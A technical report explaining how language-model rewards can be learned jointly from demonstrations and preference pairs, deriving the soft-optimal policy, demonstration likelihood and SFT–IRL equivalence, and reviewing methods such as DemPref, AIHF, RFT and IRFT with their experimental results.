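# Learning one reward from demonstrations and preference pairs: joint inverse reinforcement learning objectives for language models

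## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the idea of one reward behind both

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it good at answering questions, so developers then fine-tune it on data about what good answers look like. Most of this data consists of demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration is a prompt with one response that somebody wrote or chose as a good answer. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label recording which one a rater preferred.

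Standard practice uses demonstrations and preference pairs in separate stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate the demonstrations. They then use the preference pairs to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and train the language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to produce responses that score well. An alternative that took shape around 2024 is based on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximizes it. Writing a good answer and picking the better of two answers are both behaviour. If the same reward lies behind both, researchers can estimate it from both datasets at once.

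### One prompt, two kinds of evidence

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate demonstrations and preference pairs with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. The demonstration is a reply advising the student to acknowledge the delay politely and give a reason, with a short draft that apologizes and names a new date. The preference pair contains this reply and another (say you were busy; professors have to live with it), and a rater marks the polite reply as better.

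These records carry different information. The demonstration has no second answer to compare it with, so it doesn't explicitly show which answers are worse, or by how much. The label on the pair ranks two answers but doesn't show whether either is good, since a rater may have to pick the less bad of two poor responses. A single comparison also conveys little information, at most one bit, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes in the context of teaching robots.

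Comparisons are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe that people are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one, and that asking users for ideal responses at scale would be prohibitively expensive.

In the email example, the demonstration is also the winner of the pair, but real demonstrations and preference pairs usually come from separate datasets. The main joint method for language models is Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Their larger experiments use about 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Despite the method's name, a language model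 generated the UltraChat dialogues, and GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels. In their smaller experiments, Li and colleagues instead used 10,000 responses that had already won a comparison as demonstrations, which is why the definition above includes "wrote or chose".

### The sequential pipeline

In this section, x is a prompt, y is a whole response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y in reply to x. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and in this literature the policy is the language model.

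The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses the demonstrations and nothing else, and it minimizes

L_SFT(π) = − average over demonstrations of log π(y|x).

Lowering this loss means raising the log-probability of the demonstrated responses. One can also describe the same stage as closing a gap between two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

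KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all responses. It equals zero when p and q coincide and is positive otherwise, and exchanging p and q generally changes its value. If πE stands for the distribution from which the demonstrators' answers come, the policy that minimizes the SFT loss on unlimited data is the one that minimizes KL(πE ‖ π). Robotics has an older name for this procedure, behaviour cloning, and Sun and van der Schaar place SFT under it.

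The second stage fits the reward model r(x,y) to the preference pairs. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

L_RM(r) = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead in score. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance of preferring one item is the logistic function of the difference in reward. No demonstration enters this stage.

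In the third stage developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. This stage needs only prompts, because the policy generates its own responses and the reward model scores them. The quantity to maximize is

average over prompts of [ expected reward of π − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) ) ].

Here π0 is the reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. It stays fixed, and the objective penalizes the policy for departing from it. The temperature β sets the weight of this penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to π0 and the less the reward influences it. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores become unreliable far from them. Fitting a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this report, "sequential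 pipeline" means all three stages, including SFT.

The demonstrations therefore affect the final model mainly through π0, which is both the starting point of the third stage and the reference point for its penalty. The reward model's loss does not include the demonstrations, so the second stage does not explicitly train the reward to score them highly. The reward model's initial weights may still carry some trace of them, since developers often start it from the SFT checkpoint, as Li and colleagues did in their larger experiments.

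### The soft-optimal policy

The objective of the third stage has an exact solution, on which every later derivation rests. Fix one prompt x and let π range over all possible distributions on responses. The objective for that prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ].

Since r(x,y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into one:

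J(π) = − β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] ).

The expression in the inner bracket would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. It does not, so divide it by its own sum. Define

Z(x) = Σ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

and

πᵣ(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ πᵣ(·|x) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals πᵣ, so πᵣ is the unique maximizer. It is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r, and the sum Z(x) is its partition function. A trained network only approximates πᵣ, because it cannot represent every distribution and the optimization is imperfect.

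From here on, we use the student's prompt as an example and assume that only three responses are possible. Response A is the brush-off, B is a bare apology, and C is an apology with a reason and a new date. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Soft-optimal probability |
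|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brush-off | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B, bare apology | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C, apology, reason and date | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The soft-optimal policy reverses the reference model's ranking of the responses, but it still produces the brush-off almost one time in five because the reference model gave it such a high probability. The policy's expected reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.32, so the objective is about 1.03, which equals log Z. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.70, with no penalty but little reward. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, so it scores only 0.39.

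Changing β moves the solution between these extremes. At β = 0.5 the probability of C rises to about 0.80. At β = 5 it falls to about 0.26, and A is again the most likely response, at 0.43.

### The shared-reward assumption

So far we have derived the policy from a given reward. In IRL, the same formula is used to infer the reward from behaviour. The assumption is that the behaviour came from a soft-optimal policy, and the goal is to find a reward that would make that behaviour likely. Joint methods apply this assumption to the demonstrators and use the Bradley–Terry model for the raters. They therefore assume that a single function r(x,y) exists for which the following hold.

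1. For a prompt x, the demonstrator's response is a random draw from πᵣ(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
2. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, a rater prefers y with probability σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ).
3. Once r is fixed, every draw and every label is independent of all the others.

If these statements are true, the joint probability of the two datasets is a product, and its logarithm is a sum with the same r in every term.

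In the running example, a large collection of demonstrations would be 18 per cent A, 29 per cent B and 53 per cent C. A rater would choose C over A about 88 per cent of the time, and C over B about 73 per cent. The demonstrator and the rater share a reward, but among demonstrations that are either A or C, only 75 per cent are C. This is lower than the rater's 88 per cent because the reference model's probabilities influence the demonstrator but not the rater.

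The most obvious part of this assumption is that writers and raters share one standard of quality. The function r has no index for who is acting, so whatever makes an answer good to the writers must make it equally good to the raters. The model therefore can't represent writers who value brevity working alongside raters who reward length.

It also treats the reference model as known. Demonstrations reveal a reward only through how they differ from what the demonstrator would have written without it, and π0 is supposed to be that baseline. When the demonstrators are people, a language model stands in for how they would have written without the reward. If the reference model has already been through SFT, it may have learned from the same demonstrations that are meant to differ from it. Li and colleagues define π0 only as "some initial policy". Their larger experiments start from a public Mistral-7B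 checkpoint that, according to Zeng and colleagues, had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, the dataset that also supplied the demonstrations.

The demonstrator's formula depends on the reward r and the temperature β only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the probability of every demonstration unchanged. The rater's formula fixes the scale of r by setting the label noise to a standard level. Combining the two formulas assumes that the chosen β is right for the demonstrators and that the standard noise level is right for the raters. An error in either number distorts how large a difference in reward each dataset seems to imply.

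Finally, the independence assumption rules out raters who are influenced by the previous pair and demonstrators who vary their answers on purpose. It is also hard to reconcile with a response that appears in both datasets, as the polite reply does in the email example.

### Two questions about the pipeline

Under this model, the standard pipeline seems arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues ask why existing methods learn a reward only from preference pairs, when demonstrations can reveal one as well as pairs can. They also ask why demonstrations and pairs are fitted in separate stages if both amount to maximizing a likelihood. Five of the tutorial's nine authors also wrote the AIHF paper, which proposes an answer.

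The division between demonstrations and preferences is well established. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for learning rewards and sorts them by the kind of feedback, with separate headings and a separate literature for each of the two. Sun and van der Schaar use "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) broadly enough to cover RLHF, since RLHF also infers an objective from human data. In that sense, the standard pipeline already includes IRL, but it learns the reward only from preference pairs and not from demonstrations.

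There are decent reasons for the existing arrangement, though. Preference pairs are cheaper than demonstrations, so a developer who wants a better reward model will prefer to buy more of them. Separate stages are easier to run and debug, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint training may need substantially more computation. The likelihood of a demonstration is also harder to compute than that of a comparison, because it requires Z(x), which depends on the reward of every response the model could have given, rather than the rewards of just two responses.

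Li and colleagues argue for joint estimation by considering what happens when good preference data is scarce. A reward model fitted to a few pairs will be inaccurate, and reinforcement learning will then optimize for its errors, while a large stock of demonstrations that contain information about the same preferences are not used to fit the reward model. This is a fair criticism of the reward model, but it doesn't show that the pipeline as a whole wastes the demonstrations, because they have already shaped π0, which multiplies the exponentiated reward in the final policy. Both approaches use all the data but combine it differently, and statistical analysis and experiments are needed to determine whether one combination is better.

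### Precursors in games and robotics

Learning from both kinds of feedback predates its use in language models. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agents first imitated human play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers fitted a neural network reward model to those judgements using the Bradley–Terry model. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game's true score, which let the team run many experiments.

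Combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore far before reaching any reward, preferences without demonstrations produced no progress. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance, which Ibarz and colleagues attributed to a rather weak human player.

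This was still mostly the kind of division of labour that RLHF later adopted, with demonstrations training the policy and comparisons training the reward. In an optional step, the team also used the demonstrations to train the reward. They paired clips from the demonstrations with clips from the agent's early play and automatically labelled the demonstration as the better one. These labels could matter, since preference feedback badly damaged performance in the game Private Eye except when they were used. One game is thin evidence, but IRL methods for language models also score a demonstration against the model's own output, a comparison that follows from the gradient of the demonstration likelihood.

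The first of these methods to model both kinds of data with one explicit reward was DemPref, a robotics method that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They describe a trajectory ξ, a robot's complete sequence of states and movements, by a short list of hand-chosen features Φ(ξ), and take the reward to be a weighted sum w·Φ(ξ), so learning the reward means learning the weights w. They assume that a person demonstrates ξ with probability proportional to exp(βD · w·Φ(ξ)), and chooses between two trajectories by the logistic rule with a separate coefficient βR. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a flat prior over w, uses the demonstrations to form a rough estimate, and refines that estimate with each answered comparison. In a user study with a robot arm, 15 participants rated the robot as better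 at learning what they wanted under DemPref than under IRL from demonstrations alone.

Palan and colleagues also raised a doubt about their own premise, citing research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drove themselves. Such a driver's demonstrations and preferences reflect different rewards.

The journal version, by Bıyık and colleagues, adds a theorem on the order of collection. If the robot picks each comparison to be as informative as possible, then gathering demonstrations first yields at least as much information about the reward as gathering them last. This is because demonstrations are equally informative at either point, but the robot can choose better comparisons once it has a rough belief about the reward. The theorem does not support the sequential pipeline, because it only concerns which data to collect next. DemPref keeps the demonstrations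 in its belief about the reward throughout, whereas RLHF fits its reward model without such a prior.

Both DemPref papers make a simplification that matters for language models. A demonstration's probability has a normalizing sum in its denominator that depends on w, but the posterior in both papers omits this sum. As a result, the posterior favors the weights that give the demonstrated features the highest reward, regardless of how well the alternatives would score. Only the cap on the length of w (at most one) and the later comparisons limit this. That may be tolerable with a handful of features, but a neural network has no such natural cap and could keep raising its reward for the demonstrations indefinitely.

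Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied the general form. They treat any piece of human feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, and give it the probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(b · r(c)) / Σ exp(b · r(c′)),

with the sum over all options c′ in C. The coefficient b measures how reliably the person picks what the reward favours. It multiplies the reward where the temperature β divides it, so a high b corresponds to a low β. In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories on display, and the formula reduces to the logistic rule. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The two kinds of data then differ only in the length of the menu. For several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities together, on the condition that each is independent given the reward, and allow every source its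 own b. This is the shared-reward assumption in all but the reference model.

When a demonstration is treated as a choice from a large set of options, nobody observes that set. The analyst has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

### From trajectories to text

Joint methods for language models leave out some of the machinery used in robotics. Nobody has a short list of features that captures the quality of an essay, so these methods replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network that reads the whole text. Keeping a probability distribution over the parameters of such a network is impractical, so they replace the Bayesian belief with the single reward that maximizes the likelihood. They also stop choosing comparisons one by one. DemPref generates each question based on the answers so far, while Li and colleagues, who consider such queries too expensive in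 practice, use an existing preference dataset.

The reference model is an addition to the formula of Jeon and colleagues, which gives every option equal weight before the reward is applied. For text, a string of random characters would then start with the same weight as a sentence. Multiplying by π0(y|x) gives little weight to the many strings that are not plausible answers. This has the same effect as adding β · log π0(y|x) to the reward, and it partly addresses the worry about unseen menus, because options with very low probability under the reference model hardly count.

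Language is easier than robotics in that its dynamics are trivial. As Sun and van der Schaar note, the next state is just the old text with one more token at the end. Sampling from the current policy therefore requires more computation, but no robot or simulator.

The remaining obstacle is the number of possible responses. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 different responses of just ten tokens. In the running example, Z = 2.793 was the sum of three terms. No computer can evaluate a sum over 10^51 responses term by term, so a method that learns a reward from demonstrations has to estimate the effect of Z(x) from samples.

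## The likelihood of a demonstration

To learn a reward from demonstrations, one has to score each candidate reward by how probable it makes the demonstrated responses. Under the shared-reward assumption, a demonstration is a random draw from the soft-optimal policy πᵣ, so the score for one demonstration is

log πᵣ(y|x) = log π0(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

The objective is the average over the dataset of the log-likelihood, log π0(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). The first term does not involve the reward, so it has no effect on the fit. The second favours reward functions that give the demonstrated response a high reward. The third penalises raising the reward of any possible response, because doing so increases Z(x). Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes r(x,y)/β and log Z(x) by equal amounts, so the likelihood does not change. Demonstrations can therefore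 identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the demonstrator in the running example writes response C, the apology with a reason and a new date. The reference model gives C a log-probability of log 0.2 = −1.609, C has a reward of 2, β is 1 and log Z is 1.027. The log-likelihood is −1.609 + 2 − 1.027 ≈ −0.637, which is the logarithm of the probability 0.529 in the earlier table. If all three responses had a reward of zero, the log-likelihood would be −1.609.

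### Why Z(x) is out of reach

A language model's own probability for a response is easy to compute because the model normalizes one token at a time, dividing at each position by a sum over the vocabulary. But a reward model scores finished responses, so how much the reward should raise the probability of a given first word depends on every way the response could continue. Z(x) therefore does not split into small sums that can be computed separately.

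Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the reference model, so it could be estimated from a sample of them, but the exponential makes this unreliable. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 20β and all the others have zero. The rare response contributes about 485 to Z(x), and everything else contributes about 1. A sample of a thousand responses would almost certainly miss the rare one and give an estimate of 1 instead of 486.

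### The gradient and the model's own samples

Gradient ascent on the likelihood requires only the gradient of log Z(x), which is much easier to estimate than Z(x) itself. Let the reward depend on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. Then

∇ log Z(x) = (1/Z(x)) · Σ π0(ỹ|x) · exp(r(x,ỹ)/β) · ∇r(x,ỹ)/β,

with the sum running over all responses ỹ. The factor π0(ỹ|x) · exp(r(x,ỹ)/β) / Z(x) is the soft-optimal probability πᵣ(ỹ|x), so the sum is an expectation under πᵣ. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

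∇ log πᵣ(y|x) = (1/β) · [ ∇r(x,y) − expected value of ∇r(x,ỹ) when ỹ comes from πᵣ ].

Samples from πᵣ are enough to estimate this expectation without knowing Z(x). The method therefore uses the model's own responses, even though its only human data is demonstrations. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrated response and lowers the reward of the responses the policy currently produces.

If the parameters in the running example are the three rewards, a demonstration of C has the gradient (−0.179, −0.292, +0.471). The entries for A and B are minus their soft-optimal probabilities, and the entry for C is one minus its probability. Adding this gradient to the rewards raises the probability of C from 0.53 to 0.70. An update that replaces the full expectation with a single sample from the policy is noisy but right on average. If the sample is C, the rewards don't change, and if it is A,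 the brush-off, A's reward falls by one and C's rises by one.

A demonstration has no second answer to compare with, so a sample from the policy serves as one. No rater has ranked this sample below the demonstration, and it may well be better, but the update still lowers its reward. This does no harm on average if demonstrators write such answers as often as the policy does, because the demonstrations then raise the reward as often as the samples lower it. With one demonstration per prompt, the offsetting increases have to come from demonstrations of similar answers to other prompts.

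### The bilevel problem and Lemma 3.1

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied this likelihood to language models using demonstrations alone. Five of the six authors also worked on AIHF. They state the task as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization nested inside another:

- Upper level: choose θ to maximize the average of log π_θ(y|x) over the demonstrations.
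- Lower level: find π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(x,y;θ).

This is maximum-likelihood IRL, which is a bilevel problem. Solving such problems usually requires second derivatives to track how the lower-level solution changes with θ, and these take too much compute for a large model. Lemma 3.1 in the paper avoids them by turning the bilevel problem into a max-min problem.

The proof takes two steps. The earlier derivation of the soft-optimal policy showed that the KL-penalized objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ πᵣ), so its largest value is β log Z(x). Dividing by β gives

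log Z(x) = max over π of [ expected r(x,ỹ)/β − KL(π ‖ π0) ].

Substituting this into the log-likelihood reverses its sign and turns the maximum into a minimum. After dropping log π0(y|x), the problem is

max over θ, min over π, of the average of [ ( r(x,y;θ) − r(x,ỹ;θ) )/β + KL(π ‖ π0) ],

where y is a demonstration and ỹ comes from π. The reward player tries to separate demonstrations from generated text, and the policy player tries to close the gap without straying from the reference model. The two players also minimize KL divergences in opposite directions. Fitting the reward minimizes KL(πE ‖ πᵣ), the same direction as SFT, while improving the policy minimizes KL(π ‖ πᵣ), which *Retaining by Doing* (2025) identifies as the direction of KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

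A poorly trained policy makes the reward appear to fit the demonstrations better than it does. In the running example, with log π0(y|x) added back, the soft-optimal policy gives the bracket a value of −0.637, which is the true log-likelihood. The bracket equals −0.309 at the untrained reference model and 0 for a policy that always answers C. The excess over the true log-likelihood is always KL(π ‖ πᵣ).

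In practice the average runs over a finite dataset. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error for rewards between 0 and C and a reference model whose log-probabilities are at least −B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the likelihood estimated from N demonstrations is within (C + B) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) of its true value. For C = 10, B = 500, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, that is about 7, which is loose. As stated, the bound applies only to a reward fixed in advance, not to the one that best fits the data.

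### The alternating algorithm

Li, Li and colleagues solve the max-min problem with an algorithm they call Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT). Each of its T rounds has three steps.

1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a set of demonstrations.
2. The reward model takes K gradient steps, each of which raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the generated response, scaled by 1/β.
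3. A reinforcement learning algorithm moves the policy towards the soft-optimal policy for the new reward.

Generating text is slow, so a large K saves time, but it makes the samples stale. The paper proves that the smallest expected squared gradient over the run falls at a rate of 1/√(TK) + 1/T. The proof assumes that the third step finds the soft-optimal policy exactly, and it guarantees only a stationary point, which need not be the best reward. The researchers set T = 1 in their experiments with RFT, training the reward on the whole dataset and then the policy once. The 1/T term does not shrink when T is fixed at 1, so the theorem guarantees little about the version they ran.

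Another difficulty is that, while the policy stays fixed in the reward step, a flexible reward can widen the gap between demonstrations and samples without limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the plain difference with log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ) ), and Zeng, Liu and colleagues do this in their experiments. The reward step then becomes ordinary reward modelling on synthetic preference pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred.

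This substitution changes what the algorithm estimates. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the best reward under the new loss is log( πE(y|x)/π(y|x) ) plus a constant, where π is the policy that generated the losing responses. In the running example, the first round compares the demonstrators with the reference model and recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2 exactly, so the policy then matches the demonstrators. In the next round, winners and losers come from the same distribution, so the best reward is the same for every response, which returns the policy to π0. The only reward that stays the same from one round to the next is half the true one (0, ½, 1), under which C has a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.53. The exact likelihood gradient does not have this problem, because it is zero once the policy matches the demonstrators. Practical versions may not run into it either, because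 they run only one or two rounds and do not solve each step fully, but running more rounds would not necessarily improve the result.

### When the term is the same as SFT

Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as π0 is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ), because π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) then equals π(y|x) and Z(x) equals 1. If the reward can be any function, searching over rewards is therefore the same as searching over policies. Reward fitting and SFT both maximize the log-probability of the demonstrations, so the fitted policy is the SFT policy.

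Suppose ten demonstrations for the student's prompt contain A once, B twice and C seven times. SFT fits the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Unrestricted IRL with β = 1 fits the rewards log(0.1/0.5), log(0.2/0.3) and log(0.7/0.2), or −1.61, −0.41 and 1.25. The soft-optimal policy for these rewards has the same probabilities as SFT. A different β or π0 would change the rewards but not the policy. This equivalence is specific to demonstrations alone, because adding preference pairs that depend on the same reward can change the fitted rewards and therefore the policy.

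*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) likewise concludes that SFT is a special case of finding an implicit reward. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a version for individual tokens. They show that SFT maximizes the same objective as inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method that learns the long-run value of each action, if later tokens are not discounted and the method adds no penalty on the reward. An SFT model's log-probability for a token then equals the token's reward plus the change in a value function from one position to the next. To get a usable score, they subtract the token's log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. In one example, they changed a multiplier in a worked arithmetic answer from 1.2 to 2.2, and the score dropped at the wrong digit but changed little elsewhere.

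Li, Vu and colleagues then used this score for reinforcement learning and improved on SFT across four pretrained models and four instruction-following benchmarks. This is consistent with the equivalence, because SFT already gives the policy that best fits the demonstrations, and optimizing the score further moves beyond that policy in the same direction as SFT. However, the paper's bound on the reward's error assumes a strongly convex penalty, so it does not cover the unpenalized case in which SFT and IRL coincide.

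The gradient leads to the same result. If β log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) replaces the reward and the language model itself serves as π, the gradient for one demonstration is ∇ log π(y|x) minus the expected value of ∇ log π(ỹ|x) under π. That expectation is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so only the SFT gradient remains. Li, Li and colleagues use this form as the basis for Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), a self-play method that requires less computation because it trains only the language model. IRFT differs from SFT because it samples from an earlier version of the model and its loss applies a log-sigmoid to the difference between the demonstration and sample terms. Either change is enough to stop the sampled term from averaging to zero. Any gain over SFT must come from these changes, since maximizing the exact likelihood is equivalent to SFT.

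### What a restricted reward changes

IRL and SFT can give different results when the reward cannot take every possible form. Suppose the reward in the running example may depend only on whether the response apologizes. Nine of the ten demonstrations apologize, so IRL raises the total probability of B and C to 0.9. It divides that total between them in the reference model's ratio of three to two, so A, B and C get probabilities of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. SFT gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. In general, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum likelihood finds the policy closest to π0 among those whose average features match those of the demonstrations. With a uniform reference model, this is maximum-entropy IRL, an older method, as Zeng and colleagues note. Whether the result is better than SFT depends on the features. Here the restriction discards the demonstrators' clear preference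 for C over B, but with few demonstrations it could equally discard noise.

Li, Li and colleagues use a three-response example to argue that IRL is less extreme than SFT. The reference model gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ equal probability, and the only demonstration is y₃. SFT moves all the probability to y₃, while their IRL solution keeps some on the other two. This requires an assumption that appears in the caption of their table: the reward lies between 0 and R. The best such reward is R for y₃ and 0 for the others, which gives

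π(y₃) = e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)) and π(y₁) = π(y₂) = 1 / (2 + e^(R/β)).

The printed table has a 2 in the numerator for y₁ and y₂, which would make the probabilities sum to more than one. The probability of y₃ is 0.58 at R/β = 1, 0.987 at 5, and 0.9999 at 10, so the IRL solution approaches the SFT solution as R grows.

The bound therefore accounts for the whole difference. Requiring the reward to lie in [0, R] is equivalent to requiring log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) to vary by at most R/β between responses. SFT under that constraint would give the same probabilities. The example is a fair argument for regularization when data is scarce, but one can regularize SFT without learning a reward.

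A more general argument for IRL concerns distribution shift. A model that imitates demonstrations token by token may make a small mistake, reach a context that no demonstration covers, and make worse mistakes from there. Zeng, Liu and colleagues cite older results in which the error bound for imitation grows with the square of the sequence length. Zeng and colleagues repeat this argument in their tutorial but also cite newer work in which exact minimization of the SFT loss has guarantees that do not deteriorate on long sequences. The equivalence also casts doubt on the argument, since unrestricted IRL ends at the same policy as SFT and would make the same mistakes. Any advantage has to come from how a particular reward network generalizes or how training proceeds, and only experiments can establish that.

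### What demonstration-only reward learning achieved

Li, Li and colleagues tested whether their methods could separate good answers from bad ones without seeing any bad ones. They trained only on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, they measured log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The preferred responses had higher probability under RFT and IRFT, but lower probability under SFT. The measure compares whole responses, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so a difference in length within a pair could affect the gap.

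In a related experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, RFT also produced responses with higher reward scores than SFT did. The researchers used the same external reward model, trained on human preferences, to select the 10,000 demonstrations and later to score the results. The training data therefore reflected preference information, even though neither method trained on pairs.

In the main experiment, IRFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic, from 59.47 to 61.03 per cent. The model had already gone through SFT. The IRFT run used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and no explicit reward model, and generated new responses ten times. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.9 to 57.7, while the other five rose. Other schedules gave averages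 between 59.85 and 61.02 per cent, the highest from the second iteration of SPIN, an existing self-play method. The experiment supports training against the model's own samples but gives almost no reason to prefer the new algorithm to SPIN. On the smaller Pythia model, the best average was 37.69 per cent, against 37.27 for SFT.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about the reward itself, because they trained a separate reward model and tested it on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with known winners. They started from a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through SFT, and used UltraChat demonstrations as winners and the policy's own responses as losers. After two rounds the reward model's accuracy was 69.8 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for a score based on the starting model's log-probabilities. Accuracy rose from 37 to 80 per cent on ordinary chat and from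 74 to 88 per cent on reasoning, but fell from 62 to 49 per cent on safety, no better than guessing. In the AIHF paper, Li and colleagues had warned that demonstrations cannot convey precise preferences about safety, where it matters exactly which answers are permissible.

The policy's leaderboard average also rose, from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent, and its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversations, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 after one iteration but fell to 3.29 after two. In a separate summarization experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4o as judge, the smaller model's win rate against the larger one rose from 24 per cent after SFT to 33 per cent. The larger model had gone through RLHF, so human preferences had shaped these demonstrations too.

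A reward trained to distinguish demonstrations from generated text may learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar (*InverseRLignment*, 2024) noticed this problem when they used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations for much smaller models, since a classifier could separate the two by GPT-4's phrasing. They therefore trained the classifier to separate the small model's responses after SFT (π_SFT) from its responses before SFT (π0), so that both came from the same network. An ideal classifier of this kind recovers log( π_SFT(y|x)/π0(y|x) ), which is the reward that unrestricted IRL would find at β = 1.

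Sun and van der Schaar then generated many responses from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 preferred these to ordinary SFT responses in 68 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 93 per cent on helpfulness. They also compared them with responses selected in the same way by a reward model trained on human preference pairs. The demonstration-based reward won more often on harmlessness (42 to 23 per cent; the rest were ties) and less often on helpfulness (32 to 38 per cent). GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also judged the responses, so the results may favour a reward learned from its own answers.

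*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits what the reward can depend on. Its method, PARED, represents each response by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the response's length, and the proportions of several topics. PARED trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses, and uses the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward. The demonstration likelihood also contrasts demonstrations with the policy's responses, but it is a different objective. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children.

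On held-out data, the classifier ranked a random demonstration above a random model response 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. The response this reward scored highest out of 16 beat a randomly picked one in only 58 per cent of decided comparisons. Telling a demonstrator from a model is easier than ranking one model's responses, and the 16 candidates were often alike.

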